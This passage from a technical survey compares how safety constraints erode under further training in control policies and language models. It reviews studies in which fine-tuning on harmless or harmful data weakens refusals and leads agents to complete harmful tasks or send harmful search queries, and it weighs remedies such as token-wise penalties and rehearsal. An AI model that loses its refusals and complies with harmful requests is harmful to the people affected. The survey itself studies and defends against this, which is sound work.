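| No safeguard | 0.069 | 0.084 | 0.070 |
| Reward penalty only | 0.056 | 0.042 | 0.060 |
| Shield only | 0.051 | 0.034 | 0.031 |
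| Both | 0.044 | 0.054 | 0.040 |

Using both safeguards gave the lowest rate just after a switch, but the shield alone did better on the other two measures. These results are hard to interpret because traffic had a 50% chance of switching at every step. With about 500 switches in 1,000 steps, traffic was changing almost constantly in both the "early" and "late" periods. Without a safeguard, the rates in the two periods were nearly identical.

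The experiment also did not test an ordinary shield with a fixed limit, so the improvement may come from shielding itself and not from adjusting the limit. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the evaluation lacks a full analysis of task performance, so it is unclear how much the extra caution reduced driving ability. The agents did not start from a constrained policy, so the results provide little evidence about the erosion of learned constraints. The reward penalty is zero when the ratio is below 1, so a slow change such as gradual wheel wear might never trigger it.

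## Loss of safety training when language models are fine-tuned

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, and its action is the next token, a word or part of a word. Safety training uses example answers and reinforcement learning based on human preferences to make the model decline harmful requests and, if it can use tools, avoid harmful actions. Developers usually set no numerical cost limit, so researchers measure erosion by comparing how often the model behaves harmfully before and after further training. If the requests and settings are the same both times, the whole difference comes from the change in the model's weights.

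### Testing whether safety training survived

The usual test gives a model a set of harmful requests and has a judge score its answers. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) collected 330 requests for *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibits. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful.

The harmfulness rate depends on the score at which an answer counts as harmful. Qi and colleagues count only answers that score 5, while *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) counts any answer that scores above 1 on a similar scale, including a mostly unhelpful answer with one useful detail. Comparing a model with its own starting point is therefore safer than comparing rates between studies.

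A model that refused every request would pass a test that only counts refusals of harmful ones. So researchers also count refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a running process. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, ran both kinds of test after fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions. They found that adding too many safety examples to the training data could make the model refuse harmless questions.

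### Ordinary instructions weaken refusals

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety training. They fine-tuned two safety-trained models, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, using supervised fine-tuning, which makes a model more likely to produce the answers in a dataset. The datasets were Alpaca and Dolly, which contain everyday instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which contains conversations about images. Each model went through the data once.

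| Harmfulness rate | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Fine-tuning Llama on Alpaca raised the number of answers with the worst score from 1 to 53 out of 330. The team used the officially recommended batch size and learning rate for Llama, so careless settings were not the cause. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally led to greater losses of safety. More passes through the data did not always increase the loss, probably because an overfitted model also gets worse at answering harmful requests.

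Refusals of requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were among those that weakened most, for both models and all the datasets. Each category therefore needs its own score, as does each of a robot's hazard states.

### Newer models and agent tasks

In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned newer models to act as agents, which carry out tasks with tools. The supervised training data showed only harmless web browsing or programming. The researchers then gave the models harmful tasks and counted how many each model completed and how many it refused.

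| Before → after tuning | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| **Web tasks** | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% |
| GLM-4 9B | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% |
| **Programming tasks** | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% → 66% | 15% → 3% |
| GLM-4 9B | 63% → 72% | 14% → 1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58% → 86% | 6% → 3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30% → 42% | 40% → 37% |
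| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |

Every model completed more harmful tasks after tuning, but completing a task depends on capability as well as on not refusing. Tuning also raised the Llama model's success on harmless web tasks from 2% to 22%. Qwen2.5 completed four times as many harmful web tasks after tuning, even though it refused more of them. The paper reports that refusal rates fell consistently, but its figures contradict this for two of the three models on web tasks.

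Refusals are a better measure of a lost constraint. They fell sharply for Llama on web tasks and for Llama, GLM-4 and Gemini on programming tasks, but hardly at all for GPT-4o mini. GLM-4 and Qwen2.5 refused only 3% of harmful web tasks before fine-tuning, so they had almost no constraint to lose on those tasks.

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models also did worse on broader safety tests, which covered hazardous knowledge, gender bias, toxic language and truthfulness. The declines were similar for all its fine-tuned models, including those trained on ordinary agent data. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, did not fall, so a team that tested only capability would have missed the decline in safety. But the models differed in how much they misbehaved as agents, so the general safety tests could not replace direct tests of agent behavior.

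### Rewards for mathematics and code

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a closer analogue to reward-only tuning than supervised fine-tuning, which has no reward. The model writes its own answers, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, whether or not it is safe.

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, compared six models trained this way with their starting models. They also tested two models that had learned mathematical reasoning through supervised fine-tuning. The tests used five sets of harmful requests, and an automatic classifier judged the answers. Pooling the paper's results over all 1,418 requests gives these rates:

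| Starting model | Further training | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reward, mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reward, mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reward, code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reward, mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reward, mathematics (GRPO) | 59.8% | 51.1% |
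| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reward, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% |

Cho and colleagues conclude that training with verifiable rewards maintains safety. On average, the rate of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points with reward-based training, which used the reinforcement learning algorithms GRPO and REINFORCE++, and rose by 24.8 points with supervised training.

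However, the average fell only because of the two models that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already gave harmful answers to 60% of the requests. The other four models all became slightly more harmful. On the largest set, of 1,000 requests, the 32B model's rate of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, too large an increase to attribute to chance. The results therefore support the weaker conclusion that reward-based training eroded safety much less than supervised training did.

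The training objective included a very weak KL penalty. The team trained its own models with a penalty coefficient β of 0.0001 at 7B and 0.001 at 32B. Under the optimal policy for this objective, a reward of 1 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β), which is e¹⁰⁰⁰ even with the larger β. The penalty therefore places almost no limit on how far the policy can eventually move to earn reward.

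Cho and colleagues also prove that the best penalised policy is exactly as safe as the starting model if an answer's chance of success is statistically independent of its safety. The warehouse shortcut breaks this condition because the unsafe action earns more. The condition is plausible for mathematics problems, but the proof treats each request separately, so it does not cover how training on mathematics problems can change the answers to harmful requests through shared weights.

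Yong and Bach found much larger losses in models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters that had been trained on harmless reasoning tasks such as mathematics and code. On 313 harmful requests, the models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time before this training and 60% to 95% of the time after it.

Most of these models had undergone supervised fine-tuning. The paper lists two as trained only with reinforcement learning, but one, Nvidia's Nemotron, started from a model that had already learned reasoning through supervised fine-tuning. Its loss of safety may therefore predate its reward-based training. The paper lists the other, UniReason, as a Qwen3 model with no supervised stage, so its result conflicts more directly with Cho and colleagues' findings.

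When Yong and Bach asked the reasoning models to classify the same harmful requests as safe or unsafe, the models still labelled them unsafe 95% to 99% of the time. Testing whether a model can classify a request as harmful therefore does not show whether it will refuse the request.

### Rewards for search

In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters as search agents, which write queries, read the results and then answer. The models earned reward for correct answers to harmless factual questions and for using the right format.

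Ordinary refusal tests showed no loss. On a scale from 0 to 100, Qwen's refusal score went from 91.8 before training to 92.5 after it, and Llama's went from 96.2 to 97.1. The trained models often turned a harmful request into a harmless query, for example about the legal consequences of a crime. But the trained Llama model still sent harmful queries in 57.1% of cases when it searched the web, which the refusal scores did not capture.

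The difference became much clearer when the team made the models search before they could refuse. The trained models then sent more harmful queries than their starting models, often several in a row. The effect appeared with both reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, and was larger with GRPO. Over 200 training steps, the models got better at answering factual questions while their queries became less safe in this test. The team trained each of its 16 combinations of model, algorithm and search system only once, but the effect went in the same direction in all of them.

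The size of the effect is less certain. The paper reports that query safety fell by up to 68.6% for Qwen and 69.6% for Llama relative to the starting models, but elsewhere it presents the 69.6% as the effect of forcing the trained models to search early. Isolating the loss caused by fine-tuning requires comparing the starting and trained models under the same forced search.

*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan et al., 2025) compared three systems: a model answering from memory, the same model with a search tool, and a version trained with rewards for correct answers. The search tool alone made harmful answers up to twice as common as in the original model, and training raised this to as much as three times.

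Adding a search tool changes the model's situation but not its weights, so the increase in harmful answers with search resembles a shift effect. The further increase after training is erosion. If the original model gave harmful answers to 10% of requests, the maximum increases would bring that to 20% with search and 30% after training, so the shift effect and erosion would each account for half of the total rise. The real split could differ because the two maximums may come from different models or tests.

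### An agent that stayed cautious

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) reports a case in which most of the safety training survived later training for helpfulness. The study used 144 simulated tasks, most of them legitimate requests that carry some risk. In one, a user asks for a larger dose of a patient's diabetes drug without giving the amount. Before safety training, a Qwen model guessed the new dose and changed the patient's record. After safety training, it asked the user for the amount.

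The four starting models all performed poorly on safety, so Plaut first trained them to be safe and then to be helpful. He used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of stored examples, one better than the other. To measure how much of the safety training survived, he calculated:

persistence = [ safety(safe, then helpful) − safety(helpful only) ] / [ safety(safe only) − safety(helpful only) ]

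The brackets give the training each model received. A value of 0 means helpfulness training completely reversed the effect of safety training, and 1 means it had no effect on safety. The average was 0.84, and individual models ranged from 0.64 to 1.05. When Plaut reversed the order, safety training removed nearly all the gains from helpfulness training.

The training data may explain part of this. The helpfulness scores of the stored examples were almost uncorrelated with their safety scores, so helpfulness training did little to favor unsafe responses. DPO also learns from a fixed set of examples, whereas a policy trained on reward can discover unsafe shortcuts by trial and error. Plaut also acknowledges that the helpfulness training may simply have been ineffective.

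The models that stayed safe were less helpful than those trained only for helpfulness. Across all the training arrangements, safer models tended to be less helpful, even though the stored examples included behaviour that scored well on both safety and helpfulness. The result shows that a learned constraint can survive later training, but not that the later training achieved its full benefit.

### Why the results conflict

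| Study | Further training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Supervised, everyday instructions | Most harmful answers up by 12 to 26 points |
| Hahm and colleagues | Supervised, agent tasks | Completed harmful tasks up by 9 to 43 points |
| Yong and Bach | Mostly supervised, reasoning | Harmful answers up from under 5% to 60–95% |
| Cho and colleagues | Reward, mathematics and code | Up by 1 to 4 points in four models, down in two |
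| Yang and colleagues | Reward, search | Refusals unchanged, but less safe queries when forced to search first |
| Zhan and colleagues | Reward, search | Up to three times as many harmful answers as the original model without search |
| Plaut | Preferences, helpful agents | 84% of the safety gain kept |

The source of the training data partly explains the differences. A model forgets less when it learns from its own answers, as in reinforcement learning, and Chen and colleagues found that this mattered more than the KL penalty. Cho and colleagues' 32B models fit this explanation, but the comparison was not controlled, because the supervised and reward-based versions also learned from different problems and different amounts of data.

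The search agents also learned from their own attempts, but their training rewarded search queries that closely followed the user's question. If the question is harmful, such a query is harmful too. Solving a mathematics problem has no similar connection to harmful requests.

Differences in the KL penalty explain little of the variation in safety loss. Cho and colleagues found small losses with a very weak penalty, while Yang and colleagues' search agents became less safe even with a KL penalty in their training objective. In Plaut's experiments, doubling the penalty coefficient β from 0.05 to 0.1 left average persistence at 0.84. Safety training had also produced a large change under the same penalty, so the penalty alone cannot explain why the later change was small.

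An average that includes models with little or no safety training, such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, can make a fine-tuning method look safer than it is, because those models have little safety to lose. Plaut avoided this problem by adding safety training before the helpfulness training, but the safety training was recent and used the same kinds of task. It may have been easier to retain than a developer's general safety training, which has to carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

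Tests also differ in what they detect. The reasoning model s1.1-32B, made by supervised fine-tuning, gave harmful answers to 44% of requests in Cho and colleagues' tests and to at least 60% in Yong and Bach's, which used different requests and a stricter judge. For agents, the choice of test can determine whether a loss of safety is detected at all. Yang and colleagues' search models would have passed a check comparing refusals before and after training, and the team found the loss only when it examined what the models searched for.

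## Causes and remedies in language models, compared with control policies

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for why language models lose their safety training. Further training may weaken whatever a model learned earlier, including safety. Safety training may be easy to undo because it mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Finally, updates for the new task may push the weights in a direction that makes refusals less likely. More than one explanation may apply to the same model.

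### Forgetting, tested by reversing the order

In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on pairs of tasks in both orders. One task in each pair taught a skill, such as answering school science questions, and the other taught a form of safety, such as recognising toxic statements or answering questions without relying on stereotypes. If fine-tuning erodes all earlier learning equally, a skill learned first should suffer as much as safety learned first.

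In all nine pairs, putting safety first reduced its accuracy more than putting the skill first reduced the skill's. The average loss was 18 percentage points for safety and 4 for skills, but individual safety losses ranged from 1 to 47 points.

The team relates these losses to the shape of the training loss. After the first task, the weights lie near a minimum of that task's loss. If later training moves them by Δθ, the first task's loss rises by about:

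½ Δθᵀ H Δθ

H is the matrix of second derivatives, which is large where the minimum is sharp. Two of the three safety tasks had much sharper minima than the skills did. Sharpness accounted for 85% of the variation in average forgetting, though there were only six tasks. EWC relies on a similar approximation.

Retraining on 5% of the safety data, or about 110 examples, nearly restored the lost accuracy. Much of what the model had learned was therefore either still present or very quick to relearn. However, none of these tasks tested refusals, and some of the loss may reflect confusion over answer formats. For example, after training on yes-or-no questions, the model labelled toxic statements with 53% accuracy, which is close to guessing.

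### Refusals that depend on the first few tokens

Llama-2-7B-Chat opens 96% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues argue that safety training works largely by making such openings likely.

A Llama 2 model with no safety training gave harmful answers to 69% of harmful requests, but to only 2% when each answer was started for it with "I apologize, but I cannot". When the safety-trained model was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful answers 42% of the time. The KL divergence between the two models on harmful answers was also much higher at the first few tokens than later.

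A hypothetical example shows why this makes refusals fragile. Suppose safety training cuts the chance of a compliant opening from 70% to 1%, but a compliant opening still leads to a harmful answer 90% of the time. The rate of harmful answers falls from 63% to 0.9%. If later fine-tuning raises the chance of a compliant opening to 30%, the rate rises to 27%, even though the model's behavior after the opening has not changed.

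The team fine-tuned the safety-trained model on 100 harmful examples. After six updates, the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 88%, and the early tokens changed most. This was a deliberate attack, but the team argues that early tokens also matter when the fine-tuning data are harmless.

A stronger test is to make the safety training deeper. The team trained the model further on 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, mixed with ordinary instructions. When the first five tokens of a harmful answer were supplied, the rate of harmful answers fell from 42% before this training to 3% after it. The model also lost less safety when fine-tuned on harmless data, although harmful data could still undo its training. Some of this benefit may have come from the extra safety training rather than its depth.

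*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that safety training in stages suppresses unsafe tokens later in an answer more strongly than ordinary preference training does. For token positions 20 to 100, its measure of this suppression was 9.0 with staged training and 3.3 with ordinary preference training.

Only the model's behaviour seems to be shallow, not its ability to detect harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the marker that normally opens the model's turn into the middle of an answer and reads the network's internal activity there. That activity distinguishes harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly as the answer gets longer. This is consistent with Yong and Bach's models, which still classified requests as unsafe after they had stopped refusing them.

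### Task updates that oppose safety

To test for direct interference, researchers calculate two gradients at each step, one that improves the new task and one that improves answers to a set of harmful requests. The two conflict if their dot product is negative. *NeuronGuard* (2026) found such conflicts in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps. But two unrelated gradients would also conflict about half the time, so the evidence is convincing only if conflicts are clearly more common than that.

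*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) removes the conflicting part of the task gradient with the same projection as PCRPO, the algorithm on the KUKA arm. It then adds the safety gradient unchanged, with a weight ρ:

update = g′_task + ρ g_safe

Here g′_task is the projected task gradient. Projecting only the task gradient always gives safety priority. PCRPO instead projects both gradients near the cost limit, and *NeuronGuard* chooses at random which gradient to project, so that it does not consistently favor either objective. Each method protects safety only for small steps and only on requests similar to those used to compute g_safe.

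The conflict may also be concentrated in certain attention heads, the parts of a language model that combine information from different tokens. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) found that the conflict varied greatly between heads, and that freezing the most conflicted ones during safety training preserved more of the model's general ability without making it less safe. This result concerns skills lost to safety training, so it doesn't show that freezing the same heads would protect refusals from later task training.

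### A stronger penalty on the first tokens

If refusals depend on the opening, a penalty can concentrate on it. Qi, Panda and colleagues replace the usual supervised loss with:

loss = − Σₜ (2/βₜ) log σ( βₜ log[ π(yₜ) / π₀(yₜ) ] )

Here yₜ is the token at position t in the training answer. π is the tuned model and π₀ is the original, both given the request and all earlier tokens. σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The constant βₜ acts as a separate KL weight for each position.

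The gradient shows how this works. It equals the ordinary supervised gradient multiplied by:

wₜ = 2 / (1 + Rₜ^βₜ), where Rₜ = π(yₜ)/π₀(yₜ)

Rₜ and the multiplier both start at 1. The multiplier shrinks as the tuned model makes a token more likely than the original did. The team set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. When a token is ten times as likely as it was under the original model, its gradient is 48% of the ordinary size at the first position, 2% at the next four and 89% after that.

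| Llama-2-7B-Chat after tuning | Harmful answers, ordinary loss | Harmful answers, token-wise penalty | Task score, ordinary loss | Task score, token-wise penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

Before tuning, 1.5% of the model's answers were harmful. The penalty prevented most of the loss of safety, but it also made the improvement in mathematics about a quarter smaller than with ordinary tuning. A second model, Gemma, had little safety to recover, because ordinary tuning never raised its rate of harmful answers above 3%.

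The penalty is computed only on the new training data, so when that data is harmless, it never directly constrains answers to harmful requests. It can protect those answers only through shared weights, just as a KL penalty computed on the states a robot currently visits can protect its behavior in other states only indirectly. The multiplier also never reaches zero, so a long enough training run can still change the opening tokens.

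### Mixing in chosen safety examples

A simpler remedy is to add examples of refusals to the training data. Pham and colleagues sorted 2,483 safety examples by whether the request was harmful and whether the answer refused it, and found that refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most. Their behaviour-aware sampling method therefore uses only these refusals, and one version draws equally from each category of harm.

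They added the examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions and tested the tuned model with requests designed to bypass refusals:

| Safety examples added | Unsafe answers, random choice | Unsafe answers, refusals balanced by category |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

With no safety examples, the rate was about 58%. Choosing examples carefully helped most with around 100 to 150 of them, but the number of examples mattered more. For instance, 250 random examples did better than 150 chosen ones. The abstract reports a 41% reduction in harmfulness with 0.05% more data, but the matching result in the tables uses 100 examples, which is 0.5% of 20,000.

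The model refused more harmless requests as the number of safety examples grew, while the safety gains levelled off. Doubling the number of chosen examples from 500 to 1,000 lowered unsafe answers by only 1.5 percentage points. An engineer should therefore add safety examples gradually and stop when refusals of harmless requests outweigh the gain in safety.

The paper lists its main model as Llama 2 7B, not the safety-trained chat version. If that is right, the main experiment is more about adding safety during fine-tuning than retaining it. The choice of examples also helped on two instruction-tuned models, though less so with 100 examples, where the average harm score (on a scale from 0 to 4) fell from 0.83 to 0.70 for Llama 3 and from 1.09 to 0.97 for Qwen2.5.

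### Continual-learning methods

Continual learning is the study of how to train one network on a series of tasks without losing the earlier ones. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treated safety as the first task and the user's data as the second. They trained Llama 2 7B on 5,000 refusals of harmful requests and 5,000 answers to harmless requests that sound harmful. They then fine-tuned it on school mathematics, film-review classification or programming, with these methods:

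- EWC penalises changes to weights that mattered for safety.
- Learning without Forgetting (LwF) keeps the network's last hidden layer close to its original output on the user's data.
- MagMax merges the models from the two stages, taking the larger change for each weight.
- A-GEM projects the task gradient as in gradient surgery, using stored safety examples.
- Dark Experience Replay (DER) stores safety examples with the original model's logits and penalises changes to those logits.
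- Refresh Learning mixes stored safety examples into training and adds a brief unlearning step before each update.

DER's loss is:

loss = task loss + λ · average of |f(x) − z|²

Here f(x) is the current model's logits for a stored request x, z is the original model's logits, and λ is the penalty's strength, not a cost multiplier.

| Method | Harmful answers: mathematics | Harmful answers: reviews | Harmful answers: programming | Mathematics score | Programming score |
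|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tuning | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% | 24.8 | 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% | 23.8 | 8.5 |
| LwF | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 20.4 | 18.9 |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 2.2% | 9.3% | 22.8 | 14.6 |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 22.6 | 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 22.0 | 18.9 |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 22.0 | 20.1 |

The three methods that used stored safety examples all kept harmful answers below 2%. With EWC, most of the loss of safety remained after mathematics training, and the programming score fell by more than half.

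Fine-tuning on the same mathematics dataset raised the share of harmful answers to 66% here but to only 3.3% in Qi, Panda and colleagues' experiment, which started with Meta's own safety-trained model. The tests and training settings also differed, but the gap suggests that the quality of the original safety training may matter as much as the later data.

Alssum and colleagues then made 10% of the user's data harmful, so that the training objective itself favoured harmful answers. After mathematics training, A-GEM's rate rose to 16.6%, while DER's was 2.3%. At 30% harmful data, DER's rate was still below 5%, while LwF's reached 60%. With only 50 stored examples and 10% harmful data, DER's rate was still just 3.5%. But DER also made the model refuse 14% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, compared with 1% after ordinary tuning.

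The paper gives the same three rates of harmful answers for LwF on clean data and on data that are 10% harmful. This may be a copying error, so LwF's results need checking.

### Does KL distance predict forgetting?

*RL's Razor* proposes that the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the starting model, measured on the new task, predicts how much the model forgets. A single predictor would make all these remedies easier to tune.

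Its clearest test uses a small network that labels images of digits and clothing. The team fine-tuned the network to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different policies could score perfectly. The team then measured how much worse the network had become at recognising clothing.

| Possible predictor | Share of variation in forgetting explained |
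|---|---|
| KL(π₀ ‖ π) on the new task | 96% |
| KL(π ‖ π₀) on the new task | 93% |
| Weight changes, scaled by importance as in EWC | 58% |
| Total size of weight changes | 34% |

For language models, KL(π₀ ‖ π) explained 71%. The weak result for importance-scaled weight changes fits with EWC's mixed record.

The paper also explains why on-policy training, in which a model learns from its own current outputs, might cause less forgetting. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, training reweights answers that the model already gives. Under certain conditions, it converges to the policy closest to the original among those that always succeed. But the network forgot even less with supervised training than with reinforcement learning when the team calculated the set of correct labels closest to its original outputs and trained it on those.

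Later work supports parts of this account. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), supervised training on a large Qwen model's answers caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model, whose own outputs were presumably closer to those answers. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a model with a version of itself as the teacher, and reports a better balance of learning and forgetting than with GRPO. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) adds the qualification that, if KL does determine forgetting, a poorly matched teacher causes extra forgetting even when the model trains on its own outputs.

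Other results weaken the evidence for a link between KL and forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52. When they trained a small Llama model on general-knowledge questions, learning from its own initial answers produced a smaller KL than learning from a larger model's answers (39 against 48), but more forgetting (35 points against 29). In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), a model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its earlier skill than a supervised one despite a larger KL.

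Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, challenge the role of on-policy data in preserving performance on other tasks. Earlier comparisons of supervised and reinforcement learning changed several things at once. This team trained small models to match a larger teacher's token probabilities, and varied only the source of the training answers (teacher or student), the direction of KL in the loss, and the learning rate. At the lower learning rate, average scores on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. At a rate five times as high, they fell by 11 to 14 points, whether the teacher or the student wrote the answers.

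This undermines the claim about on-policy data more than the claim about KL, because a lower learning rate may keep the model closer to where it started. The students had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a teacher's full probabilities carry much more information than a reward. Still, lowering the learning rate is easy, so it makes sense to try it before switching to a training method that needs more compute.

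### From skills to safety

Almost all of this evidence concerns skills. Chen and colleagues included two safety tests among the tasks they checked for forgetting, but they report only an average over all tasks, which could mask a loss of refusals.

Harmless training tasks also contain few or no harmful requests, so the KL divergence measured on them may not reflect changes in refusals. Even on a harmful request, the average divergence over tokens can be small when the probabilities for the first token have changed a lot, just as the average over states can be small when the policy has changed at the warehouse walkway.

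Nor does staying as close as possible to the original model guarantee safety. Cho and colleagues derive a bound on the change in safety under a KL penalty. For the best penalised policy, the same algebra gives the change exactly:

change in safety = Cov(s, w) / E[w], where w = exp(g/β)

Here s is an answer's safety, g is its chance of success, and the covariance and average are over the original model's answers. Suppose 2% of an agent's original attempts are unsafe, and unsafe attempts succeed 90% of the time while safe ones succeed 30% of the time. The closest policy that always succeeds keeps only the successful attempts, in their original proportions:

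(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.3) = 5.8%

Unsafe behaviour has nearly tripled even when the KL divergence was the smallest possible. *RL's Razor* therefore gives some reason to expect that reinforcement learning causes less accidental forgetting, but not that a model will stay safe when unsafe answers are more successful.

### Language models and control policies compared

| | Control policy | Language model |
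|---|---|---|
| Where the earlier behaviour is stored | Weights shared with the task | Weights shared with the task |
| What the later objective leaves out | Cost | Refusals and other safe behaviour |
| Available anchor | Prior policy | Safety-trained model |
| What else usually changes | Dynamics, which can raise cost without any training | Training data; sometimes tools |
| How to measure harm | Running cost with a numerical limit | A judge's score, which depends on the standard |
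| Whether later training favours violations | Yes, if violations earn reward | Not usually with harmless data; yes with harmful data and some rewards |
| Testing in hazardous situations | Needs a simulator or risks damage | Needs only a written request, unless the model controls real tools |
| Sign of too much protection | Slow or inactive robot | Refusals of harmless requests |

Of the remedies, rehearsing stored examples transfers best between control policies and language models. DER keeps a language model's outputs on stored requests close to those of the original model, much as behavioural cloning did for the game-playing agents that Wołczyk and colleagues trained. Fifty safety examples were enough for DER, and 100 examples were enough for a simulated robot arm. Rehearsal is easier for language models because anyone can write a harmful request, while a robot's hazardous states have to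 come from a simulator or from past incidents.

EWC also performed poorly in both settings. It failed to stop the KUKA arm from running into its joint limits, and it left harmful answers at 45% after mathematics training. A better-chosen penalty strength might work in either case, but preserving important weights has not reliably preserved safe behaviour.

The token-wise penalty transfers to control policies only as a general idea. It works in language models because refusals are usually decided in the first five tokens, so the engineer knows where to apply a high βₜ. A robot can reach a critical decision at any time step, so the equivalent is a high KL weight in hazard states, which the engineer first has to identify.

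Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code causes only mild forgetting, but that finding does not carry over to a robot that gets more reward by violating its constraint. When a model is fine-tuned on harmless data, the loss of refusals is mostly a side effect, and a few hundred examples can counteract it. At the warehouse walkway, however, the reward favours the shortcut on every visit. In the closest language-model experiment, which used harmful user data, gradient projection became less effective and LwF eventually failed, while DER held up. This is encouraging for rehearsal, but the harmful data were a fixed set, whereas a policy that keeps exploring can find new violations that the stored examples do not cover.

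Rolling a language model back to its original weights restores its original behaviour, as long as its tools and instructions haven't changed, but rolling a robot back to its prior policy does not remove the shift effect.
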